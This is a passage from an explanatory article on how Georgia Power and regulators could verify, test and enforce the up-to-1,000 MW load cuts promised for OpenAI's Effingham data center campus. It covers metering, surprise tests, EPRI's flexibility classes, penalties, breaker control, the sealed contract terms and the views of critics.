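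The 133 MW difference is about 4 percent of the campus's full load, so a few large jobs starting or finishing could hide it. A slow campus could also hide it deliberately by cutting more than required. If it took five minutes to ramp down but then settled at 2,040 MW, its metered 15-minute average would be 2,233 MW, the same as that of a campus that cut on time. The operator would still have waited four minutes longer for the full cut.

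PJM has traditionally accepted hourly readings of power use from customers who provide emergency demand response, but it requires readings every minute from those who sell it fast reserves. ERCOT's rule for large loads in Texas requires readings at least every ten seconds. No public document gives the interval for the Effingham campus.

Readings every ten seconds would be enough to check a one-minute ramp. On a steady ramp, each reading should be about 167 MW lower than the last, so the operator could notice a problem after 20 or 30 seconds. The utility and the campus would also need synchronized clocks, because a 20-second disagreement about when the signal arrived could cause a cut that met the deadline to be recorded as a failure.

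The utility should take these readings from its own meter where power enters the site. Estimates between readings, like those in the London trial, would be a poor basis for a penalty. A billing meter accurate to 0.2 percent would be off by no more than about 6 MW at full load. Readings from individual buildings would still help engineers find which part of the campus failed to respond.

### Tests before and after connection

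Before a site draws much power, engineers can send it simulated signals and check that the controls respond correctly. They can also deliberately cut the communications link to see how the servers respond. Southern Company's checks on a new site already cover curtailment and ramping, but a control system that passes at 500 MW may still fail at 3,200 MW.

A surprise test gives much stronger evidence than one OpenAI schedules. With a day's warning, OpenAI could postpone urgent jobs, fill the campus with work that is easy to pause, and put extra engineers on duty. The utility should choose the test times and include some hot afternoons, when cooling takes a larger share of the power and users are busy.

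Testing would be fairly cheap, at about $1 million per test for OpenAI. Cutting 1,000 MW for 15 minutes would lose 250 MWh of computing, if output falls in proportion to power. At Southern Company's normal ramp limit, returning to full load would take 50 minutes and lose about another 417 MWh. The total cost is based on $1,500 per megawatt-hour. The utility would also have to prepare other plants to reduce their output, because the test would remove 1,000 MW of demand from a live grid.

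A handful of tests can't establish very high reliability. A campus that failed 14 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing 20 tests in a row, and at four tests a year, 20 tests would take five years. The utility could collect more evidence by testing one building at a time, perhaps every month, but those tests wouldn't reveal a fault in the link or software that controls the whole campus. It would still need to test the whole campus as well.

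### Work that moves and load that returns

If OpenAI shifted 300 MW of live requests from Effingham to another data center supplied by Georgia Power, the Effingham meter could show a full 1,000 MW cut while the utility's total load fell by only 700 MW. The extra 300 MW might also overload lines near the other site. To catch such shifts, the contract could require OpenAI to report its load at every site on the same grid and credit only the net reduction.

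The boundaries matter in Emerald AI and Oracle's trial because PJM runs the grid in both Ashburn and Chicago. A shift from Ashburn to Chicago like theirs could relieve crowded power lines in northern Virginia, but during a PJM-wide shortage, any increase in Chicago's load would offset part of the reduction in Virginia.

This kind of check would be harder at data centers that OpenAI rents. The meter there may cover other companies' computing too, so an auditor would need records of where OpenAI sent its requests. OpenAI might reasonably ask to keep those records confidential, since they would show how many people use its products and where it has spare chips.

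The utility also has to keep measuring after the event ends, to check that the load doesn't return too quickly or climb above its earlier level while the campus catches up on delayed work. Fifteen-minute averages are inadequate here too, because they can't distinguish a gradual return from a sudden one. A load rising at Southern Company's limit of 20 MW per minute would raise the average by 300 MW from one interval to the next, as would a sudden 300 MW jump at the boundary between them.

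The dispatch signal needs a separate limit on how fast a campus ramps back up. Emerald AI and its partners give a five-minute return as an example, which was harmless for a 130 kW cluster. Restoring 1,000 MW in five minutes would mean ramping at 200 MW per minute, ten times Southern Company's normal limit.

### EPRI's Flex MOSAIC classes

Before a utility can test a campus, it and the customer have to agree on what the campus should be able to do. An account in EPRI Journal (2026) describes these talks as a "circular loop" in which the utility asks what flexibility the customer can offer, and the customer replies that it first needs to know what the utility wants.

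EPRI developed Flex MOSAIC as a common vocabulary that sorts flexible demand into classes. Its *DCFlex Flex MOSAIC™ Framework* (2026) matches each class to a set of grid needs and defines a change in demand, how long it lasts, how much notice the site gets and how often the site should be available. The change is in *net demand*, the power the site takes from the grid, so a campus can qualify by pausing jobs, using batteries or both.

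An earlier draft from EPRI described the classes in plain terms. Later versions may differ in detail.

| Class | Name in the draft | What the site can do | Grid needs it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Baseline | Provide some reserve | Frequency control |
| B | Emergency resource | Supply itself during a grid outage | Class A's, plus relief for transmission lines |
| C | Planned peak reduction | Reduce its load at peak times | Class B's, plus relief for congestion at the peak |
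| D | Advanced flexibility | Respond quickly or for a long time | Class C's, plus at least one more |
| E | Fully dispatchable flexibility | React on command | All of them |

Classes D and E also cover long spells with little wind or sun and balancing supply and demand during the day. Georgia Power's stated purpose, reducing load when demand is highest, sounds most like class C. A surprise one-minute cut would be closer to D or E. The utility's public outline doesn't include the notice and duration needed to determine which class applies.

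The classes could save utilities from studying every campus as a special case. They could also help with a problem CSIS identifies in current grid studies, which add up the worst-case demands of a site's computers and batteries even though the batteries could offset the computers' load. A planner is more likely to drop that assumption if the site has passed a test of a defined capability.

But EPRI's *An Open Letter to the Power and Digital Infrastructure Industries* describes the framework behind the classes as non-binding and says that EPRI doesn't set standards. The classes are also still changing. Uptime Institute reported that EPRI had completed two rounds of development and recently begun a third. A utility that wanted to enforce a class would have to write the tests and penalties into its own contract.

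### What happens after a missed cut?

The simplest remedy is a charge for each megawatt-hour the campus fails to cut. If the charge is less than the computing is worth, OpenAI would save money by paying it and keeping the chips running. The break-even charge is about $1,500 per megawatt-hour for average computing, or $4,500 if computing is worth three times as much on a busy afternoon.

PJM calculates its penalty by dividing the yearly cost of new capacity by 30 hours. If that capacity costs $100,000 per megawatt per year, the penalty is about $3,333 per megawatt-hour. This would be enough to make OpenAI pause most training, but perhaps not to make it turn away paying customers during working hours.

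A utility can also reduce the credit it gives the campus. If OpenAI delivered only 800 MW in repeated tests, Georgia Power could count on 800 MW in its plans and charge OpenAI for supplying the other 200 MW. This is fair to other customers, but new power plants take years to build, and the utility would be 200 MW short in the meantime.

A much stronger remedy would limit the campus to 2,200 MW at all times until it passed a new test. Losing 1,000 MW of computing would cost OpenAI about $36 million a day at the average price, which would give the company a strong reason to fix the problem quickly. The utility would also be certain of its 1,000 MW if it could enforce the limit.

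None of these charges helps the operator during the emergency. If the campus is still drawing 3,200 MW when it should be down to 2,200 MW, the operator has to find another 1,000 MW or disconnect customers.

### Software or a switch?

A utility can disconnect a customer by opening a *circuit breaker*, a heavy switch that stops the current in a fraction of a second. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius call this kind of cut a "blunt instrument" that doesn't suit high-performance computing. Emerald AI sells the alternative, but the description is reasonable.

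| | Voluntary cut by the campus's software | Switch controlled by the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About a minute or less in small trials | A fraction of a second for each circuit |
| Size of the cut | Adjustable | Whatever the circuit is carrying |
| Effect on computing | The software chooses which jobs to slow or pause | Servers on that circuit stop unless they have backup power |
| If the operator of the campus refuses | No cut | The cut still happens |
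| Main technical risk | Some servers miss their commands | Load drops too suddenly |

OpenAI's software could start the cut, and the utility could check the meter after a minute. If the campus was still drawing 2,300 MW, the utility could open a circuit carrying 100 MW. If the campus had ten circuits carrying 100 MW each, the utility could also make the full cut itself over a minute by opening one every six seconds.

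If a circuit opened, backup batteries could run its servers for a few minutes while they saved their work, and the load on the grid would still drop immediately. Without batteries, one open breaker could interrupt a training run that spans several buildings, and the campus's load could fall by much more than 100 MW.

A switch would let the utility cut the load even if OpenAI were unwilling to act, which is the utility's strongest argument for having one. OpenAI's strongest objection is that a mistaken signal or a hacked control system could shut down part of the campus. A reasonable compromise would let the utility use the switch only after the software had missed its deadline. Georgia Power's outline leaves open whether the utility would have such a switch.

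### What Georgia has made public

A nondisclosure agreement covers the sealed contract's terms, according to the cover letter that Haswell, Georgia Power's director of regulatory affairs, filed with the contract on August 27, 2026. The table shows what is disclosed in that letter, Georgia Power's July outline and its August 26 joint statement with the staff of the Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC).

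| Term | In the public documents |
|---|---|
| Total service | 3,210 MW |
| Length of the agreement | 25 years |
| Flexible load | Up to 1,000 MW |
| When Georgia Power can call for a cut | "During certain times" |
| Notice, ramp and duration | Not given |
| Maximum hours or events a year | Not given |
| Baseline or firm service level | Not given |
| Meter readings and tests | Not given |
| Penalty for a missed cut | Not given |

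Staff at the Georgia Public Service Commission have seen more than the public. According to the commission's joint statement, they reviewed the contract and its supporting documents and met with the company "on numerous occasions". But they were checking whether the contract protects smaller customers from costs. The statement contains no finding about whether OpenAI can deliver the 1,000 MW or how Georgia Power would measure it.

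Georgia Power's twice-yearly public reports may reveal more, since they have to include an overview of the large data center customers' performance and an "operational update". Those could include the date and size of each cut, but the statement doesn't require either. It also doesn't list what the public summary of OpenAI's contract had to cover. When the staff approved the deal, Kann and Swartz noted that it was unclear how detailed such summaries would be.

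### The critics and the companies' replies

NRDC and its two partners asked the PSC staff to object to the contract and to make the main terms of large contracts public, including the contracted load, minimum bill, collateral and any curtailment provisions. They also suggested that the commissioners vote on any contract above a threshold such as 500 MW or $1 billion. OpenAI's contract is more than six times the suggested size.

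The letter from the contract's main opponents is almost all about who pays if OpenAI leaves early or uses less power than expected. That focus is understandable, since households could be paying for new power plants for decades. But the opponents mention curtailment only once, and they don't press regulators on whether it would work or ask for tests, meter data or penalties for a missed cut.

Others focused on the secrecy. Jeffrey Beauvais of One Hundred Miles, a coastal environmental group, told the commissioners that the "complete lack of information about this contract is deeply troubling", according to AJC (2026). Mark Woodall of the Sierra Club joked that he had read the 100-page contract in about five seconds, according to The Current (2026).

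Commissioner Alicia Johnson said in August that a customer needing so much energy should expect "an equal amount of rigor and scrutiny", Kann reported. Her colleague Peter Hubbard questioned whether the contract had enough financial protection for ratepayers. After the staff negotiated changes, Johnson said the agreement had "appropriate safeguards", and Chairman Jason Shaw called its protections for residential customers some of the strongest in the nation.

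The advocacy groups were only partly satisfied. In a Sierra Club statement, Maggie Shober of the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy said the joint statement didn't explain how Georgia Power calculates the cost of serving data centers, or what happens if OpenAI needs less power and the utility can't find another buyer. The Sierra Club wants the commissioners themselves to have a say in future contracts. Liz Coyle of the consumer group Georgia Watch told Kann and Swartz that the joint statement was "full of 'ifs'".

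Georgia Power replied that the contract had "strong financial safeguards" and would benefit all customers, and that it supported the staff's review. OpenAI said it would work constructively with the commission and pay the project's energy and infrastructure costs. Both companies addressed the complaint about costs, but neither explained how anyone outside the companies and the commission could check a load cut.

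Georgia Power defends keeping the terms secret by saying that publishing them could put it at an economic disadvantage. That is a plausible reason to withhold prices, because large customers in Georgia can choose their power supplier and a competitor could use the figures to undercut Georgia Power. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the maximum hours of cuts or the results of a test. The utility could publish the time of each signal, the cut it requested and the cut it received without revealing what OpenAI pays.

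OpenAI has a better reason to keep detailed meter readings private, since rivals could use a second-by-second record to tell when it starts and stops its largest training runs. Georgia Power could keep that information from rivals by giving the full readings to the PSC staff and publishing only a short summary of each event.

### Does OpenAI's promised audit cover the cut?

In its July announcement, OpenAI promised that an independent firm would audit the project every year and that the results would be public. The audit is meant to help ensure that the project meets the announcement's commitments, one of which is that the campus will be "designed to proactively reduce its power consumption" before high demand affects residents. On a plain reading, the audit therefore covers demand response.

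The audit may not cover much of the promised cut. The commitment concerns what the campus is designed to do, and doesn't mention the 1,000 MW, a response time or a number of hours. An auditor could inspect the control system, conclude that it can reduce power, and approve the project without examining a real cut. OpenAI hasn't named the auditing firm or described its methods, and there will be no cuts to examine until the campus starts drawing power.

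The promise still goes further than the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which OpenAI has also signed. Power Magazine reported that the pledge has no binding enforcement and that the White House gave no indication of independent audits or penalties. OpenAI plans to turn its local promises into a Georgia Community Compact with "clear accountability measures". If the compact required the auditor to compare Georgia Power's signals with ten-second readings from the site meter, residents could learn each year how much load the campus had cut and how long it had taken.
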